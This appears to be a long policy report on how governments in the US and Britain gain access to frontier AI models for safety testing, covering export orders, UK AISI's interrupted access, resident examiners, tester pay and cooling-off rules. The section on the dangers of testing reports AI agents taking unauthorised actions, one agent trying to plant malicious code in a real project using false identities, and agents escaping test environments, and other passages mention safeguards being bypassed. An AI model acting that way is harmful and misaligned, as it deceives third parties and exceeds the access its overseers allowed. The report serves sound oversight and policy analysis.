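A voluntary framework can work like a licence if companies fear the consequences of declining. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, two people familiar with the matter said in July that the administration had begun deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models. It had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate, since an official request can have much the same effect as an order without being a formal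 approval.

Companies had good reason to take such requests seriously after what happened to Anthropic in June. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the safeguards on two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. Within about a day, on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

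The order's legal basis was doubtful. The department relied on a 2018 export control law, but when a foreigner sends a prompt to a model on American servers, the software never leaves the country. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond any power Congress had granted. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

The US government could therefore switch off a model before it had a settled way to test one. It apparently relied on Amazon's view of Anthropic's safeguards instead of having to rely on Anthropic's own. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also builds competing models, so it is hard to tell whether its interests favored Anthropic. It is unclear whether anyone outside Amazon had confirmed the finding when the department acted. CAISI could have done so, but no rule required officials to consult it.

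Rasser proposes a security review agency with a statutory basis, emergency powers designed for AI, and safeguards against capture. Critics would say that industry or politicians could capture such an agency. He replies that unverified claims by private companies already determine public outcomes, which is also a form of capture. This is a good argument for a fixed procedure, but a president who wanted a particular answer might still get it.

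A bill in the House of Representatives would have private organisations do the testing instead. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CAISI would certify "independent verification organizations", and each large developer would have to hire one and give it sufficient access to company materials. The verifiers would report their audits to CAISI. The government would need to hire fewer testers, but each company would choose and presumably pay its own auditor. A verifier known for strict audits might lose customers, unless CAISI assigned verifiers or checked a sample of their work.

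### The seventeen days in Britain

Britain had the opposite problem from Washington, in that it had capable testers but no power over the companies. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked what the government could do to delay a model if UK AISI found that it might help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The responsible minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the government believed in regulating AI at the point of use, and he pointed to laws covering particular sectors. Such laws can govern a hospital that uses a model, but they do little about a developer that is about to release one. When asked which companies had given the institute early access, Narayan replied in another answer, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the government gives no running commentary on the models it tests.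 Parliament therefore could not tell how complete the voluntary access was.

The American shutdown of Fable and Mythos revived the question in June. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister stressed that UK AISI had tested both models before release. A peer replied that the institute had found ways around the safeguards, including ways to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have the legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister again said that sector regulators were best placed to handle the risks.

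Skilled testers find some way around the safeguards of nearly every model, and companies often repair what testers report, so the peer's example is less damning than it sounds. A rule that blocked any model with a known weakness would block nearly all of them. A power to stop releases would need a threshold, based for instance on how much skill and time an attacker needs and how much harm could follow. But the exchange did show that nobody in Britain had the authority to decide that a weakness was too serious for a model to be released.

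Pressure for legislation grew over the summer as AI agents escaped their test environments. In July Narayan told a Commons committee that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, and that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were already giving the institute early access. In September the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to ask him whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 23 September Narayan (2026) told the chair of the Commons business committee by letter that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

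The next day, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, the White House wanted to ensure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. UK AISI may therefore have begun to lose access before the request became public.

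On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work. The interruption is usually put at 17 days, but that figure counts from Politico's report to the Telegraph's, so the actual length may have been somewhat longer or shorter. Even a short gap matters when testers have so little time before a launch. Britain had treated access as a matter between the institute and the companies, but the episode revealed that the companies' own government could interrupt it with a request.

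*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concluded that Britain needs statutory powers for model access, a conclusion ministers had avoided. The committee listed the lack of these powers among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and recommended closing all ten. It praised UK AISI but said that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and company assessments of a model's safety differ. Several of the other gaps concern measures that would make access useful, including independent verification of safety claims, controls on models that a company uses internally before release, and a power to stop deployment.

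The government has not committed to such a law. It would normally reply to the committee within two months. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that humans must always retain control over AI. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he wants an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. An international agreement might eventually settle who tests what, but it would not secure access to models that companies release before then.

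If Parliament legislates, it will have to decide whether UK AISI itself should hold the power to demand access to models. Companies may share less with an institute that can punish them, as McCarty's model of self-regulation predicts. Parliament could instead give that power to a separate regulator and have the institute test the models. Finding such a regulator would be difficult at present because, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), no single body coordinates the regulation of AI in Britain. Companies might also still share less with the institute, since they would know that its findings went to the regulator.

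### Whether a law can reach a foreign company

A British statute might not have prevented the 17-day gap. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged, and Parliament cannot order a search of a data centre in California. It can, however, set conditions for selling in Britain, such as requiring a government test before launch.

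A government's power to compel access by threatening to exclude a developer depends on the size of its market. If a developer made 4% of its sales in Britain and 20% in the EU, a year's exclusion from the EU would cost it five times as much revenue as a year's exclusion from Britain. A developer that found the British test too intrusive could launch there late or not at all, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its models from the EU over legal uncertainty. That would also harm British users and businesses. Countries could increase their leverage by accepting one another's tests and excluding a company from all their markets if it refused testing in one.

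American pressure is harder to deal with. In September the White House only made a request, and a statute could have helped by giving companies a legal duty to submit their models in London, and so a respectable reason to decline. But the administration could have replaced the request with an export licence requirement, as it had in June. A company facing conflicting British and American requirements would probably obey the government that controls its headquarters and most of its data centres. A statute would therefore protect Britain against a company's reluctance and informal pressure from Washington, but probably not against an American order.

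A requirement tied to sales also does not cover any model that a company keeps for its own use. If developers come to use their strongest systems mainly for their own research, only the country where they operate will have a practical way to inspect those systems.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI should depend less on early access to models. It could set standards for Britain's private testing companies and deepen its research on problems such as how to verify what an AI agent has done. This work would keep the institute useful if that access were interrupted again, but ministers would not learn from it what an unreleased model can do.

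### Trade secrets, theft and the dangers of testing

Companies object that compelled access would expose their most valuable secrets. Governments already handle this problem with drugs and pesticides. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker's confidential safety data were its property. But a company that submitted such data to sell its product had no claim for an unlawful taking if the law had already set out how the government could use and disclose them. It might have a claim if the government had broken a promise of secrecy. An access law should therefore state in advance who can see a company's information and what they may publish. The EU AI Act binds officials and appointed experts to confidentiality.

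American inspectors would also need to give companies a chance to object. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that police could not punish hotel owners for refusing to show guest records unless the owners first had a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand. The court exempts a few industries with a long history of close regulation, and AI is unlikely to count as one. Such a review would slow a contested inspection, though a judge could rule within days if the law required it.

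Theft is a more serious worry, since anyone who stole a model's parameters could run it without safeguards. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks from outside testing, including theft, stolen passwords and access that someone forgot to cancel. They recommend familiar precautions, such as giving each tester only the access a task requires and setting a date when it ends. The simplest precaution is to keep the parameters with the company and let testers work on its servers, or in a secure room at its offices, and take away only their results.

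If the government tests a model on the company's machines, the company may be able to see the questions. It could then learn what the testers consider dangerous and train its next model to do well on those questions. Some questions about nuclear or biological weapons are also secret. A government might therefore test most models on the company's servers and move only the most sensitive work to its own classified facility, which would need suitable computers and very good security.

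Government testers can also cause harm. eWeek describes 122 test runs that UK AISI carried out in late July 2026 with internet access on and the developers' filters against cyberattacks off. In ten of the runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions, some of which affected real people and systems. An agent using Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created false identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and the institute found no resulting harm. Still, a law that entitles officials to the most dangerous version of a model should also require them to contain it, and should make someone other than the testers responsible for checking that they do.

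### Examiners inside the companies

Governments that test models only at release miss much of what happens earlier. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026, would station federal examiners inside the companies. An examiner who worked there every day could learn that a training run had produced something unexpected, or that staff were already using a model nobody outside the company knew about. The government could then demand a test without waiting for the company to announce a product.

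The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, and now normally keeps at least two at each operating plant. Its rules require the owner to give them office space and "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to regular employees' access and subject to the usual security and safety checks. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. A similar rule for AI would stop a company from tidying up its experiments before a visit. The commission has also limited how long an inspector can stay at one plant, so that inspectors do not become too attached to the people they inspect.

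The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but this access did not prevent a near-disaster. In March 2002 workers found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin layer of steel to hold back the pressure. The commission's staff had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the commission let it run until February. Its inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced the decision. The commission failed partly because it missed evidence of the damage and partly because senior officials let the plant keep running after the risk became clear.

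Banking offers more direct evidence about regulators growing too close to the companies they supervise. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase when traders there lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. A Senate investigation found that the bank had still left important information about the trades out of its reports to the regulator, and that examiners had failed to investigate repeated breaches of the bank's own risk limits that it did report.

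In 2009, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor, to review what had gone wrong there before the financial crisis. Beim found a related problem. Staff told him that colleagues deferred to the banks they supervised and were reluctant to speak up. Some feared losing the banks' cooperation, which they relied on for information. Voluntary AI testing creates the same dependence, and at the New York Fed it persisted even though bank supervisors had strong legal powers. People who need a company's help every day may hesitate to use a legal power if doing so would end that help.

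Investigators study disasters that happened and seldom those that supervision prevented, so these failures do not prove that stationing examiners is a mistake. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, makes a fairer comparison. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district receive more attention from supervisors than banks of similar size in districts with larger ones. The more closely supervised banks made less risky loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser worked at the New York Fed, which has an interest in the answer, but their comparison is sensible. It measures the amount of supervision rather than where the examiners sat, so it supports close supervision in general more than stationing examiners in particular.

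AI examiners would be more likely than nuclear inspectors to grow too close to the companies they examine. A nuclear inspector can check a plant against detailed technical standards, but an AI examiner would learn much of what counts as normal from the company, and might also hope to work there. Rotating examiners among companies would help with both problems. An examiner who has seen how three developers contain their models is harder to convince that a fourth developer's method is the only practical one. Rotation would also worry the companies, because examiners would know their secrets when they moved on to a competitor.

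It would be safer if examiners stationed at a company did not judge its models. They could report what the company is building and when to test it, while a separate team ran the tests and senior officials decided how to respond. That would not have prevented the delay at Davis-Besse, where the pressure came from above, but an examiner's friendships at the company would matter less. It would also require more people, because stationing six examiners at each of five companies would take about 30 specialists, roughly CAISI's entire technical staff, and leave nobody to run the tests.

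## Special pay and hiring powers

AI companies can pay specialists who are able to test frontier models several times a normal government salary. Some governments have let particular agencies pay more or hire faster. The results vary widely, and differences in maximum salary explain only part of the variation.

### Where government pay stops

The US government pays most of its professional staff on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades of ten steps each. Locality pay raises the rate in areas where private employers pay more, and OMB.report's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* puts it at 33.94% for Washington. But the total cannot exceed the rate for a level IV political appointee, which is $197,200 in 2026. The cap affects experienced specialists even in cheaper cities. In NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*, which covers the Dallas area, the top three steps of grade 15 all pay $197,200.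 Without the cap, the highest step would pay about $209,000.

Pay tables from the White House (2025) cap senior executives' pay at $228,000 and set the official rate for a cabinet secretary at $253,100. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has its own pay-for-performance system, but the salaries it advertises stop at the General Schedule's cap. NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026) advertised a CAISI post at $121,785 to $197,200.

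The EU AI Office hires many of its technical specialists as contract agents, on a scale for university graduates that runs from roughly €50,000 to €105,000 a year before allowances. They pay a special EU tax instead of national income tax, so they keep more of their salary than they would under national tax. But the starting grade depends largely on years of experience, which makes it harder to recruit in a field where many of the best researchers are young.

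UK AISI uses a technical allowance to pay more than the normal British scale. In June 2026 its *Research Engineer* advertisement gave a range of £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, £74,605 of this is basic salary and £70,395 is the allowance. The British government sometimes pays more for other AI jobs. *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (Dunton, 2026) describes a post promoting the use of AI across departments.

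Anthropic's London office advertises a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* job that, like the institute's, involves designing and running experiments on AI systems. It offers £260,000 to £370,000, plus equity. Someone at UK AISI's top level receives £145,000 and a pension contribution of 28.97% of basic salary, or about £21,600. That is about £93,000 a year less than Anthropic's lowest figure, or £187,000 less over a two-year appointment, before counting Anthropic's equity or pension. Most research engineers at the institute would be below the top level, so they would give up more.

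The gap may also be growing. An earlier version of the same Anthropic advertisement offered £250,000 to £270,000, though the company may have widened the range to cover more senior people. The General Schedule rose by 1% in 2026, according to OPM's *January 2026 Pay Adjustments*. In San Francisco, Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)* advertisement offers $320,000 to $850,000 for studying the risks of advanced models. The bottom of that range is $122,800 more than the most NIST offered for the CAISI post.

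### Ways round the American cap

Since 1990, US agencies have been able to request critical position pay (5 U.S.C. 5377) for posts that require extremely high expertise and are critical to an important mission. Agencies can offer only the extra pay needed to recruit or keep someone exceptionally well qualified. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, can approve up to 800 such posts at a time. Under OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026), a rule that took effect in August, pay is normally capped at $253,100, but OPM's director can approve higher pay without asking the president.

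Agencies have barely used this power. The Science and Technology Policy Institute found that only 34 posts had been approved since 1990, and agencies had filled three of them as of 2011. Federal Times' *Agencies rarely use special pay authorities, GAO finds* (2017) reports later totals of seven people in 2014, seven in 2015 and 34 in 2016. In 2025, OPM had authorised 65 posts, but only 25 people received the pay, about 3% of the legal limit.

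In *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority*, OPM's director, Kupor (2026), blames needless rules and approvals, which the August changes removed. The remaining procedure is slow for someone with a competing offer. An agency must explain why its other pay powers are inadequate and supply market evidence for the rate. To pay more than $253,100, it must also describe the qualifications of the person it wants to hire. OPM reviews the extra pay every year, and an employee who knew it was temporary cannot appeal if the agency cuts it.

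Approval for higher pay also comes with no extra money. If CAISI's thirty or so technical staff all earned the normal maximum already, raising their salaries to $253,100 would cost about $1.7 million a year. Raising them to $400,000 would cost $6.1 million, or about 40% of the centre's funding. In May 2026, President Trump approved salaries of up to $400,000 for as many as 400 posts in national-security investment programmes. Those posts could take up half the government-wide limit. The law does not prevent a similar arrangement for AI testers, but they do not seem to have one.

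Direct-hire authority speeds up recruitment without raising pay. Agencies can use it when they face a severe shortage of candidates. According to a CAISI advertisement for technical staff, officials do not have to rank qualified applicants or give preference to veterans. The appointment can last up to four years. New staff may also serve a one-year trial, after which they lose the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them advances the public interest, a considerable risk for someone leaving a secure job. The authority only helps an office that is hiring, and as of 30 September 2026, none of the six teams listed on CAISI's careers page was recruiting.

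The financial regulators have a much broader exemption. Congress freed the main bank regulators from the General Schedule in 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, and did the same for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2002. These agencies set their own pay scales for all their employees and try to keep pay comparable across agencies. Some of their staff earn more than a cabinet secretary. A manager can therefore make a competitive offer without asking OPM to approve the post. The bank regulators can also afford these salaries more easily because they do not rely on annual appropriations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, for example, charges the banks it supervises.

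### A high ceiling and few hires

The Department of Homeland Security recruited cybersecurity specialists slowly despite a high pay ceiling and unusual freedom to hire. Congress authorised a separate personnel system for these specialists in 2014, and the department launched it in November 2021. FEDmanager's *Filling Critical Cyber Jobs Focus of House Hearing* notes that the system is exempt from many of the usual hiring and pay rules. The department could pay specialists as much as the vice president's official salary, then $255,800, and more in rare cases.

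Defense One's *Almost No One Has Been Hired Through DHS' Much-Hyped Cyber Talent Program* (2022) reported that the DHS cyber talent management system had produced four employees in its first nine months. Nextgov's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023) compares the 21 hires made by the end of the first fiscal year with a goal of 150 offers. By 2024 the department had made 345 offers and employed 189 people through the system, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program*. FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge* reports that the department's inspector general later counted several hundred hires, compared with an original estimate of 2,000.

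The department could hire people by other means. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, hired 516 people in one year while the new system was getting started. The first hire under that system took six months, which suggests that building a new way to assess and pay people caused a large part of the delay. The inspector general also blamed inconsistent hiring practices, complex security clearances and pay that still trailed the private sector. It is hard to say which problem caused the most delay, because GAO, Congress's audit office, found that different parts of the department start counting hiring time at different points.

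CISA also paid existing staff to stay, but managed the payments badly. The Record reports that it spent more than $138 million on retention incentives between 2020 and 2024 without recording who received what. FEDmanager's *Money Meant to Retain Top Cyber Talent Was Misused by CISA* adds that at least 240 ineligible support staff received $21,000 to $25,000 a year, or between $5 million and $6 million a year in total. CISA employees told Geller, in *CISA audit sparks debate about cybersecurity pay incentives*, that the audit of these payments lacked context and could give the administration an excuse to end a vital programme. The audit showed that CISA targeted the money poorly, but did not establish how many specialists would have left without it.

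Few agencies try to find out whether special pay and hiring powers help them recruit and keep staff. In 2017, GAO reported that OPM did not track whether special payments improved recruitment or retention. OPM then took steps that satisfied GAO. But GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce Management*, published in January 2025, found that none of five large departments had evaluated whether its measures for recruiting and keeping cyber specialists worked.

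### Britain's exception for UK AISI

British departments must normally appoint civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission enforces this rule and can grant exceptions, for instance to bring in scarce skills for a fixed period. UK AISI asked for help in 2024 because the researchers it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying.

The Civil Service Commission responded with what it calls class approvals, which it describes in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). UK AISI could appoint a limited number of people to agreed types of role without asking permission each time, as long as it put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews. The commission monitored the first appointments and then raised the limit. It has since given other organisations similar approvals.

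Class approvals avoid a weakness of critical position pay because the institute has permission before it finds the candidate. The Civil Service Commission also publishes the most senior appointments. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people whom UK AISI appointed temporarily, for 24 months each, at a director's grade or pay level, including the heads of testing and alignment and several software engineers.

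The favourable account of this scheme comes from the two organisations that ran it, and neither gives UK AISI's hiring times. But the institute has built a technical staff of more than 100, so its recruitment has clearly worked better than Homeland Security's did in its early years. The hiring exception probably explains only part of this. UK AISI also had more money than CAISI and a wider pool of candidates, since it can hire people of any nationality while CAISI requires US citizenship.

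Temporary appointments require continual recruiting. If all 100 technical staff had two-year terms and half left when their terms ended, the institute would have to replace 25 people every year to stay the same size. During a six-month hiring freeze, it would lose about an eighth of its technical staff.

### Whether better pay produces better regulators

There is little evidence about how pay affects regulators themselves. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2001) found that more than 1,000 SEC employees, about a third of the workforce, had left between 1998 and 2000. Turnover fell after the agency got its own pay scale in 2002, but the end of the dot-com boom had also weakened private demand for securities lawyers, so higher pay may not fully explain the drop.

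Joseph Kalmenovitz's *Incentivizing Financial Regulators* (2021) used records of individual SEC employees from 2002 to 2017 and found that lawyers who stood to gain more pay from a promotion took part in tougher enforcement. This suggests that pay differences between grades matter as well as the general level of pay. UK AISI's salaries rise by about £20,000 from one level to the next, which gives staff below the top level a financial incentive to seek promotion.

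The best experiment is from Mexico, where Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi studied a government programme that recruited staff for poor municipalities. In *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), they randomly assigned recruitment sites to advertise either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month. The higher salary attracted applicants who did better on intelligence tests and were no less committed to public service. Candidates were also more likely to accept an offer at the higher salary. This is good evidence against the common worry that higher pay attracts people less committed to public service, although the jobs were very different from testing AI.

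In *Can Pay Regulation Kill?* (2010), Carol Propper and John Van Reenen studied the effects of England's public pay rules, which set nearly the same pay for hospital nurses everywhere, even though other jobs paid much more in some areas than in others. They found that a 10% rise in outside wages was associated with a 7% rise in death rates among patients admitted with heart attacks. Their study followed the same hospitals over time, which makes it more convincing than a simple comparison of rich and poor areas.

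Neither study shows how many good AI researchers an extra £50,000 would attract, but together they make it likely that an agency with a pay cap far below the market loses both applicants and quality. The harm would be hard to see at an AI testing office, because a missed danger does not appear in official statistics until something goes wrong.

### Staff on loan from companies

A government that cannot afford a specialist's salary can borrow one from another employer. On a British secondment, the employee usually stays on the employer's payroll, and the department may repay some or all of the cost. The Civil Service Commission lists 12 lawyers on loan to the Competition and Markets Authority for between five and eight months, under a scheme for people who work at law firms. The lawyers bring recent knowledge of how companies prepare their cases, but they also return to their firms knowing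 how the regulator examines those cases, which could be valuable to the firms' clients.

Outsiders often cannot check for conflicts of interest. The Civil Service Commission's *December 2025 Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026) lists an "Industry Secondee" at the Treasury working on reform of the Consumer Credit Act. The appointment ran for 18 months, and the commission approved its extension retrospectively. The entry does not name the secondee's employer, so readers cannot check for a conflict, though the Treasury may have managed any conflict properly.

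American law generally forbids companies from supplementing a federal employee's salary, but agencies can borrow people from universities and some nonprofits, which may keep paying them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* reports that CAISI planned to use guest researchers and nonprofit collaborations alongside ordinary hiring. Borrowing experts costs the agency less, but it gives outside organizations a say in which experts the agency gets.

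In December 2025, OPM announced the US Tech Force, a plan to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. Most would be early in their careers and earn roughly $150,000 to $200,000, paid by the agencies they joined. About 25 technology companies signed up as partners, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. They could nominate experienced managers to take leave and work in government, and they agreed to consider the programme's alumni for jobs.

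The Tech Force mainly builds software and applies AI inside government. A manager from a large technology company may be very useful there, and the conflicts of interest are often manageable. They would be much worse in a team that tests the companies' models. Someone on leave from OpenAI should not judge an OpenAI model, because a harsh verdict could hurt a future employer. If the same person tests Anthropic's models instead, Anthropic has to show its unreleased work to a competitor's employee, and it might reasonably respond by sharing less with the whole team.

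Secondees could still teach government staff how to use a new tool or build a better test, as long as they do not see other companies' secrets. The staff would keep some of that skill after the secondee left. But the employer would still decide whom to send and when to call them back.

### Where government testers come from

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI seems to publish a breakdown of where its staff worked before, but the careers of senior people give a rough picture. Jade Leung, UK AISI's technology chief and the prime minister's AI adviser, came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who became the institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor in 2024, had led research at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended. Others came from universities and nonprofits.

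The requirements for senior posts make some reliance on industry likely. In its *Chief Research Officer* advertisement, the AI Security Institute asks for a substantial record of original research in frontier AI and the independence a public institution requires. Many people with that record have worked for or with a leading developer. They may bring friendships and shared assumptions, but they also know which questions a company would prefer to avoid.

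People hired from AI developers may still own shares in those companies. CAISI's technical staff have to file confidential financial disclosures, and US law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests unless they get a waiver. A former developer employee may therefore have to sell the shares or avoid working on that company's models, which are probably the ones they understand best. Special pay makes these restrictions easier to accept but does not remove the conflict of interest.

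### Equity, access and expertise that goes out of date

Critics of special pay argue that governments can never compete with equity, and no civil service allowance can match the largest gains. An employee who received $100,000 of Anthropic shares at the start of 2023 would have about $22.5 million at the $900 billion valuation in prospect by May 2026, before allowing for the new shares issued since.

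But someone joining today cannot expect the same increase, since another 225-fold rise would make the company worth more than the world produces in a year. Salary therefore matters more to new recruits than these past gains suggest, and governments could close much of the salary gap. If UK AISI's 100 technical staff earned £105,000 on average, the middle of its scale, raising them all to Anthropic's lowest London salary would cost £15.5 million a year before employer taxes, a little under a quarter of the institute's budget. The raises would be politically awkward, because many testers would then earn far more than the ministers they advise.

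The institute has recruited well without paying that much. It advertises early access to several companies' models, plenty of computing power, talented colleagues, direct influence on government and the freedom to do research "without product pressure". These attractions seem to work, since researchers keep accepting salaries far below what the companies offer. However, nobody outside the institute knows how many strong candidates declined, and people who can afford the lower salary may differ from those who cannot. Good colleagues also help attract new hires, so a team that stops recruiting may become less attractive as its best people leave. Job security matters too, and Collin Burns's removal from CAISI may have deterred candidates for senior posts there.

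Another objection is that expertise goes out of date once someone leaves a frontier company. Suppose half of what a newcomer knows about a developer's methods becomes obsolete each year. On average, about 54% of that knowledge would still be current over a two-year appointment, and about 34% over a four-year one. Two-year appointments would keep the knowledge fresher, but the government would have to recruit twice as often and would lose people soon after they had learned how to work there.

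The objection is strongest for knowledge of how companies train their models, because government testers rarely see that work. It is weaker for elicitation, because testers practise it on each new model they receive. They can also compare models from several developers, while an employee of one company usually sees its competitors' models only after release. In that respect, a tester at UK AISI may know more after two years than on arrival.

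This recruiting advantage depends on continued access to models. When UK AISI lost access to new models in the autumn, it temporarily lost one of its best arguments for joining. A legal right to test models would therefore help with recruitment as well as testing, because candidates could count on having important work to do.

McCarty's proposal to give key officials careers that depend less on the industry would require more than two-year appointments. A tester on a 24-month contract has to start looking for another job after a year or so, and the companies whose models they test are among the most likely employers. A government could make its best testers permanent, keep their technical allowances and promote them without making them managers. It could also pay for them to spend time at universities or at testing bodies in other countries.

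## Cooling-off periods for officials who move to industry

Cooling-off periods are meant to weaken the link between officials' decisions and their next jobs by delaying the move to industry or limiting what they can do afterwards. They also make it harder for a company to gain inside knowledge of government, or friendly access to it, by hiring a former official.

Governments restrict former officials' moves to industry in several ways. A ban on taking a job stops a former official from joining a company for a time. A lobbying ban lets the official take the job but not press former colleagues for decisions. A ban on matters the official handled also allows the job, but not work on, for example, a contract the official negotiated or a model the official tested. Paid leave keeps the official on salary but away from the new employer until some of what they know is out of date. AI companies also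 use paid leave to delay staff from joining competitors. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some British staff to non-compete clauses of up to a year while continuing to pay them.

### The rules in the United States, Britain and the EU

The main American law, 18 U.S.C. 207, restricts former officials' contact with the government but does not stop them from taking a job. British and European rules can stop a move, but officials there decide case by case.

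| Who | Restriction | Length |
|---|---|---|
| US: any federal employee | No contact with the government to influence a specific case or contract they worked on personally and substantially | Permanent |
| US: any federal employee | The same, for cases that were only under their responsibility in their last year | 2 years |
| US: senior officials | No attempt to influence their former agency on any subject | 1 year |
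| US: cabinet secretaries and a few others | The same, extended to senior appointees across government | 2 years |
| UK: ministers | Must seek advice on every job, and normally may not lobby | 2 years |
| UK: former cabinet ministers | Normally may not start a new job | 3 months |
| UK: civil servants | Must check each job against the rules, and in some cases apply for approval | 1 or 2 years, by grade |
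| EU: officials | Must report new jobs, which their institution can forbid or restrict | 2 years |
| EU: senior officials | In principle, no lobbying of their former institution on matters they handled | 1 year |

A former US official who breaks these rules can go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the breach was wilful. The civil penalty is up to $50,000 for each violation or the amount the person received for it, whichever is greater. But the bans mostly cover communication, so a former official can usually tell a company how to persuade their old agency, as long as someone else contacts it. The law also lets former officials give an agency scientific or technical information under procedures it accepts. That exception is sensible for AI, since a government would want a former tester to report a dangerous flaw.

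Most American testers are probably not "senior" under this law. Apart from those in certain named posts, officials count as senior only if their basic salary, excluding locality pay, is at least 86.5% of the cap on senior executives' pay. In 2026 that threshold is $197,220. The highest salary NIST advertised for its CAISI post would fall $20 short even if all of it counted as basic pay. If an agency used special pay to raise a tester's basic salary above the threshold, the one-year ban would apply to that tester.

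Senior bank examiners must wait a year after leaving government before working for a bank they recently oversaw or for its owner. Congress passed this rule after the examiner in charge of Riggs Bank, which had failed to control money laundering, went to work for the bank. The rule took effect in 2005 and applies to anyone who served as the bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last 12 months in government. An examiner who breaks it faces a fine of up to $250,000 or exclusion from the industry for up to five years. A law that stationed federal examiners inside AI companies could copy this rule almost word for word.

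Britain changed who administers its rules in October 2025, when the government closed the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA). Ministers now apply to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, and Crown servants to the Civil Service Commission (ACOBA, 2025), though in practice the commission handles only the most senior officials and departments decide the other cases. Under the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, officials below the top grades must apply if, for example, they have dealt with the prospective employer in the past two years or seen its competitors' commercial secrets. Most people who test unreleased models would meet one of those conditions. The department can impose a waiting period or advise that the job is unsuitable.

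British enforcement is weak, with no criminal penalty like the American one. Under the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules* guidance for ministers, the Independent Adviser may publish breaches, and since October 2025 the government has been able to ask ministers who seriously break the rules to repay their severance. According to Byline Times (2026), former ministers who broke the rules in recent years faced no sanctions, and the Ethics and Integrity Commission has proposed a public "red list" of offenders. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026) reports that the Ethics and Integrity Commission also wants the rules for ministers and officials strengthened. In June, the Civil Service Commission (2026) opened its own consultation on the rules for officials.

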